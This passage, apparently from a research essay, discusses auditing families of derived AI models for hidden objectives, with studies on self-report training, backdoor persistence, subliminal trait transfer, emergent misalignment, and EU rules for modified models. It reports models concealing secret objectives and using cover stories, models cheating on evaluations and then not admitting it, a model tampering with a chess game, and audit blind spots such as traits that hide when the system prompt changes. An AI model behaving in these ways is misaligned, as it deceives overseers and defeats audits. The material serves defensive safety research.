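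Perhaps the most ambitious idea is to train models to report their own objectives. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short examples about school-level facts. In each one, the model gave a right or wrong answer, then truthfully said which it was when the user asked. None of the examples mentioned hidden objectives.

The researchers then gave the model secret objectives, such as the one about American Airlines, told it to keep them confidential, and asked whether it had a hidden objective. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of detections that are correct, and runs from 0 to 1. The original GPT-4.1 always denied having an objective and scored 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98, with a false positive rate of at most 1 per cent. It also revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of an objective's details, depending on the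 task.

In another test, the researchers gave the model a harmless cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something. On three of the four tasks, it revealed as much of the real objective as before. The training made the model more likely to admit its secret objective but did not make it less likely to pursue it.

This is an impressive result from so little training, particularly because the model was trained to admit simple errors and then also disclosed hidden objectives. But the model could read those objectives in its instructions, whereas an objective that a derivative acquires in training is not written down for it to read. Honesty training cannot make a model report an objective that it cannot detect in itself, and AuditBench's transcript models may be unable to detect theirs.

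The order of training matters too. Li and colleagues taught the model to be honest before giving it an objective, but an auditor usually receives a derivative that already has one. The auditor would have to train a copy to be honest, which requires access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. That training might also disturb the objective.

Introspection adapters address objectives that models acquired in training, and Anthropic reports that they work on models fine-tuned in very different ways. But on the hardest transcript models, even the improved version in *WaXup* produced a correct description about 24 per cent of the time.

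Models without any such training also give unreliable accounts of their own behavior. AISI gave five leading models 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated in some of them. When the researchers asked afterwards, the models both described the cheating and called it wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

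A modest improvement on hard cases can uncover more affected models than a large improvement on easy ones. In the opening example, 100 easy cases and 900 hard ones remained. A perfect test for easy cases would find 100 more affected models, while a self-report tool that detected 24 per cent of the hard cases would find 216. If the tool also had a 1 per cent false positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 980 of the 98,000 harmless models, and someone would have to check them.

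## Dividing audits between the root model and its derivatives

If a root model has a hidden objective, every model made from it may have the same one. An auditor with a limited budget therefore has to decide how to divide it between the root and its descendants. The split depends partly on how reliably derivatives inherit objectives and how often they acquire new ones, but even more on whether audits of related models miss the same things.

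### What descendants inherit

Backdoors provided the first good evidence that hidden behaviour can survive further training. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that safety training did not remove the backdoors they planted in "sleeper agents". *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, still lists this among the main results on backdoors. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) that a parent model's backdoor can stay active while a developer turns the model into a programming agent, and that an attacker can make the backdoor more persistent.

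These derivatives started from weights that already contained the backdoor, whereas in subliminal learning a trait passes from one model to another through data unrelated to the trait. In the standard example, a teacher model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers starts to prefer owls too, but only if both models came from the same base model.

In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) passed such a trait down ten generations of models to find out how long it lasts. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to prefer owls, had it continue number sequences, and discarded any output that contained words. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the remaining output, and each new copy generated the numbers used to train the next, so only the first model was trained on text about owls.

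The researchers asked every generation 20 questions that required choosing an animal. The first model mentioned owls in all its answers, its student in 55.6 per cent and the tenth-generation student in 21.1 per cent. The original Qwen never mentioned them in 300 answers. These percentages combine three lineages. The researchers chose two of them because the first model produced plenty of usable numbers, so a typical lineage might lose the trait sooner.

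An audit of the teacher's behaviour would have been a poor guide to what it would pass on. Eight teachers, trained identically except for the random seed, all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their output that got through the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 per cent. Some would therefore have given a student far less to learn from than others. In a fourth lineage, the teacher wrote mostly words when asked for numbers, and the trait died out.

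In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) transferred traits more complicated than a harmless preference for owls in the same way. One teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names, although its training data contained no names or French. Another teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model.

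Dubiński and colleagues describe these results as proof that such transfer is possible, but don't estimate how common it is. In both experiments with numbers, the strongest results came from students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token as well as its text. A developer who trains only on text written by someone else's model would probably see less transfer.

Transfer is also much weaker between unrelated models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested small models that differed in their starting weights, training data, size or design. When teacher and student were copies of one model, 97 per cent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control did, typically by 35 percentage points, compared with 14 per cent of students, typically by 2.5 points, when the two came from different model families. *Subliminal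 Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. An auditor should therefore worry more about a student that shares a root with its teacher than about one that learned from another company's model.

### What derivatives acquire in their own training

A developer can also accidentally give a derivative a fault its parent never had. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave in unrelated ways. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes the first demonstration, by Betley and colleagues in 2025. They trained models to write insecure code for users who had not asked for it, and the models also became deceptive and gave malicious advice. Models trained on secure code, or on insecure code meant for teaching, did not develop these behaviours.

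The effect can be large. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three derivatives that had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance and sport respectively. On questions about other subjects, they gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time. An auditor who asked any one of these models ten such questions would have a more than 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer.

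Researchers disagree about how easily emergent misalignment occurs. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and sizes, even with the smallest possible adapters. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites Schreiber and Goldstein's attempt to reproduce it in 12 open models. They succeeded consistently in only two, and the misalignment was concentrated in the largest models. If that result holds up, most public derivatives are too small to be at much risk.

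Further training can make the fault harder to find. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier experiments showed that mixing harmless examples into the training data, or fine-tuning on harmless data afterwards, can hide emergent misalignment from general tests. The models still misbehaved on prompts that resembled the original training. Someone who fine-tunes a misaligned model for an innocent purpose could therefore produce a derivative that does better in an audit than the original model but still has the same fault.

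### Comparing policies on one lineage

Suppose a company is responsible for a root model and 1,000 derivatives. There is a 1 per cent chance that the root has a hidden objective, and if it does, all the derivatives inherit it. Each derivative also has a 0.1 per cent chance of acquiring a hidden objective of its own. If a model has a hidden objective, a deep audit has a 60 per cent chance of detecting it and a cheap audit has a 30 per cent chance. These numbers are invented to help compare policies.

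Without audits, on average 10 derivatives (0.01 × 1,000) have an inherited objective and 1 (0.001 × 1,000) has an acquired one. The chance that a derivative has both is small enough to ignore.

- It can give the root a deep audit and ignore the derivatives. This leaves 40 per cent of the inherited cases, or 4, and cannot find the acquired one, so 5 affected derivatives remain.
- It can give every model a cheap audit. If the audits share a blind spot, they all detect the inherited objective or all miss it, so 1,000 audits are no better than one. This leaves 7 inherited cases and 0.7 acquired ones, or 7.7.
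- If the cheap audits miss independently, the chance that all 1,000 miss the inherited objective is 0.7¹⁰⁰⁰, which is practically zero. A single detection leads the company to reopen the whole lineage and find the objective everywhere. Only the 0.7 acquired cases remain.
- It can do both. If the cheap audits share a blind spot and the deep audit finds everything they would, the cheap audits add nothing on the inherited objective. This leaves 4 + 0.7 = 4.7.

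For N derivatives, let p be the chance that the root has an objective, a the chance that a derivative acquires one, D the deep detection rate and c the cheap one. The average number of undetected cases is then:

deep audit of the root = N × (p × (1 − D) + a)

cheap audits, shared blind spot = N × (p + a) × (1 − c)

cheap audits, independent misses ≈ N × a × (1 − c)

both, shared blind spot = N × (p × (1 − D) + a × (1 − c))

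The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Deep audit of root | Cheap audits, shared blind spot | Cheap audits, independent misses | Both, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Root has an objective with 10% probability | 41 | 70.7 | 0.7 | 40.7 |
| Root has an objective with 0.1% probability | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Derivatives acquire objectives with 1% probability | 14 | 14 | 7 | 11 |
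| Only half the derivatives inherit the objective | 3 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| Cheap audit detects 50% | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Deep audit detects 90% | 2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

If the blind spot is shared, a deep audit of the root beats cheap audits of everything when a × c is less than p × (D − c). At detection rates of 60 per cent for the deep audit and 30 per cent for the cheap ones, the root must be more likely to have an objective than any one derivative is to acquire one. That is plausible for a root from an unknown developer, but if a large company has already audited the root carefully, cheap audits of the derivatives may be a better use of money.

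Compute costs hardly affect how to divide audits between the root model and its derivatives, because a thousand one-dollar audits cost about as much as one audit on Anthropic's scale with an expensive model.

The averages don't show how unevenly the risk is distributed. After a deep audit of the root, there is a 0.4 per cent chance that all 1,000 derivatives have an undetected objective; otherwise, about one does. No lineage is likely to have exactly the average of five. A company that could survive one bad derivative but not a thousand might reasonably prioritise the root even when the averages are equal.

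The result for doing both is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the cheap audits find nothing the deep one misses. If the two kinds of audit miss inherited objectives independently, both miss 28 per cent of them (0.4 × 0.7), and the total falls from 4.7 to 3.5. If the cheap audits detect only objectives that the deep audit misses, it falls to 1.7.

### Whether audits of siblings miss the same things

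The difference between 7.7 and 0.7 comes entirely from whether the misses are shared. Most of the existing evidence suggests that they often are, though it is indirect.

The owl experiment is the clearest example. Vo and colleagues trained and tested their models with Qwen's default system prompt, then repeated the test with an empty one. With the empty prompt, the tenth-generation students from all three lineages mentioned owls in none of their 180 combined answers, compared with 38 of 180 before. The three original teachers still mentioned owls in at least three-quarters of their answers. An auditor who always cleared the system prompt would have caught the teachers but missed every one of these students, however many audits they ran.

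The trait was still present in the students' internal activations, which were shifted in the same direction as the teachers' on all 20 questions. A real auditor could not use this test, because it requires teachers already known to have the trait. But the researchers also measured the average difference between a student's activations and the original Qwen's, magnified it, and added it to the original's activations. The original Qwen then mentioned owls in 18.9 per cent of its answers, even with an empty system prompt. This second test requires only the derivative and its root, though an auditor would still have to notice that the answers mentioned owls unusually often.

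Tools that read a model's internals may also fail in the same way across related models, so if one cannot read an objective in a model's activations, it may miss that objective in the model's siblings. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) compared the language model Vicuna-7B with two derivatives that can also process images. The attention heads, which control how a model draws on earlier parts of a text, had barely changed. Largely the same heads helped keep answers faithful to a given text in Vicuna-7B and its derivatives, but unrelated models did not share this pattern.

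Faults acquired in fine-tuning may even appear on the same questions across derivatives of the same root model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations before narrow fine-tuning could help predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards. If so, a set of audit questions that misses these faults in one derivative may miss them in many.

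Researchers could test this directly by planting a different objective in each of, say, 20 root models, making 50 derivatives of each by ordinary fine-tuning on varied data, and giving all 1,000 derivatives the same cheap audit. Suppose the audit detects the planted objective in 30 per cent of them. If the misses are independent, it will flag about 15 derivatives in each lineage, and nearly always between 8 and 22. If derivatives of the same root share all their blind spots, it will flag all 50 in about six lineages and none in the rest. The overall detection rate is the same in both cases, so researchers would have to report results for each lineage separately.

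An equivalent measure is how often the audit catches a second sibling after missing the first. This rate would be 30 per cent if misses were independent and zero if the audit had the same blind spot for every sibling. AuditBench cannot be used to measure it, because the researchers planted the behaviour in each model separately instead of letting the models inherit it from a common parent.

The truth probably lies between a shared blind spot and independent misses, but even a partly shared blind spot leaves many more derivatives with hidden objectives than independent misses would. Suppose the cheap audit can never detect half of the inherited objectives and detects the other half 60 per cent of the time. Its average detection rate is still 30 per cent. After 1,000 audits, all the detectable inherited objectives are gone, but an average of 5 derivatives still have an undetectable one. Adding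 the 0.7 acquired cases brings the average to 5.7, which is much closer to the result for a shared blind spot than to the result for independent misses.

### Making the audits less alike

A company can reduce shared misses without running more audits by using different kinds of audit on different siblings. Suppose it randomly divides the 1,000 derivatives into ten groups of 100 and uses a different kind of audit on each group. Each kind has a 30 per cent chance of detecting the inherited objective, and within a group the audits all succeed or all fail. If the ten kinds fail independently, the chance that all of them miss the objective is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8 per cent.

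| Kinds of audit | Chance that all miss an inherited objective | Affected derivatives left undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.7 |
| 3 | 34% | 4.1 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3% | 1.0 |

With three kinds of audit, the company does better than with a deep audit of the root alone, which leaves 5. Real audits would overlap more than the ones in this example, so the improvement would be smaller. Variety also doesn't help detect acquired objectives, because each derivative still gets only one audit. But a company that plans to audit every derivative anyway has little reason to run the same audit 1,000 times.

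The experiments suggest several things to vary.

- The system prompt can be the root's default, the one the derivative's developer uses, or none. In the owl experiment, this alone decided whether the trait was visible.
- The questions can start from the derivative's own training data or advertised purpose. Emergent misalignment that general tests miss may still appear there.
- The tools can differ, since one tool may easily find a behaviour that another almost always misses.
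- The point of comparison can be the parent, the root or a model from outside the lineage.
- The auditing agent can run on models from different companies, which may have different habits and suspicions.

New methods can add to this variety. For example, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a subliminally acquired trait from a student's adapter and the base model, without the training data.

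The company also needs a rule for when to reopen a lineage. It cannot do so after every flag, because at a 1 per cent false positive rate, 1,000 audits of a harmless lineage will raise about ten false alarms. If the derivatives have inherited an objective that one kind of audit can detect, that audit should flag most of its group of 100 for the same reason, whereas independent false alarms would affect about one. False alarms can also share a cause, as Llama 3.3's false confessions might, so a cluster of flags is a reason to audit the root deeply, but it does not prove a fault.

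Once the company knows the objective, it can build a specific test and run it on every sibling, but it has to know which models are siblings. When nobody has recorded a model's parent, it could help to test whether one model is a fine-tuned descendant of another, as in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026).

### When EU law makes a modifier responsible

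The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on who must assess a modified model. It imposes duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), someone who modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most advanced models).

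As a rule of thumb, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for an original model with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for any other.

Very few derivatives come close to the thresholds. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so a developer fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights would need about 79 billion tokens to reach even the lower fixed threshold. AuditBench's transcript models, which are that size, acquired their hidden behaviours from 6,000 conversations. At 1,000 tokens each, that is 6 million tokens, or about 1/13,000 of the number needed. Vo and colleagues used only 90 examples to teach their first models to prefer owls.

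The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its threshold, which it designed mainly for future models. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid burdening every hobbyist with paperwork, but it is almost useless for identifying derivatives that might have a hidden objective. A modifier who crosses it has to document only the modification, unless the original model poses systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must also assess and reduce the new model's risks.

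*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposed directly measuring how far a modification changes a model's abilities or its answers to individual questions, with computation and data as possible substitutes. Measuring behaviour would catch a small fine-tune with large effects, but it could miss an objective that shows only in rare situations, because most of the model's answers would stay the same.

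The European Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, but its summary page, *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, confirms that they will guide enforcement. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but law firm Mayer Brown's summary, *EU AI Act News* (2026), lists no change to the rules for people who modify models.

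### How the EU code treats similar models

Companies whose models pose systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The code's drafters expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, requires a company to complete a full risk assessment before releasing a model and to repeat it if, for example, further training materially changes what the model can do or tends to do.

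The code reduces these duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company can treat as a safe reference. The new model must meet three conditions for each risk:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on simple tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
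3. The company knows of no difference in the models' capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives the other two similar safeguards, it needs to do little extra work on them.

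Under the exemption, a company with a similarly safe model does not need to publish a summary of its safety report, update the report every six months or have independent outsiders evaluate the model. But it still has to do its own evaluation and report to the EU's AI Office.

In the worked example, this is close to a deep audit of one model with lighter checks of its relatives. It makes sense for dangerous capabilities, because a smaller model with lower scores is unlikely to be better at designing weapons. It is less convincing for hidden objectives, because the second condition measures only capabilities and the third covers only differences the company knows about. A sibling that acquired a hidden objective in its own training could meet all three conditions. If the reference model had an objective that its assessment missed, a sibling with the same objective would count as similarly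 safe.

The reference model may not have had a full assessment under the code either. A model can also qualify if it was on the market before the code came out, as long as the company knows it well and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

Under the code, if the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped on every model that relied on the first one. In the worked example, a detection in the root would eventually lead to new assessments of its relatives, but people could keep using those models in the meantime.

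### Which versions companies assess

The guidelines treat everything a company does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of that model's lifecycle. A company that fine-tunes its model for programming or customer service therefore still has one model, in several versions. The code requires it to consider the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and any that are widely used. A company could comply without auditing each minor version separately.

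Anthropic and OpenAI also concentrate their audits on the models that customers build on, which is sensible when a fault in such a model would affect every version derived from it. They have published much less about how they check the derivatives that customers make on their services. Egler and colleagues built an agent to audit every such fine-tune, but as a research experiment.
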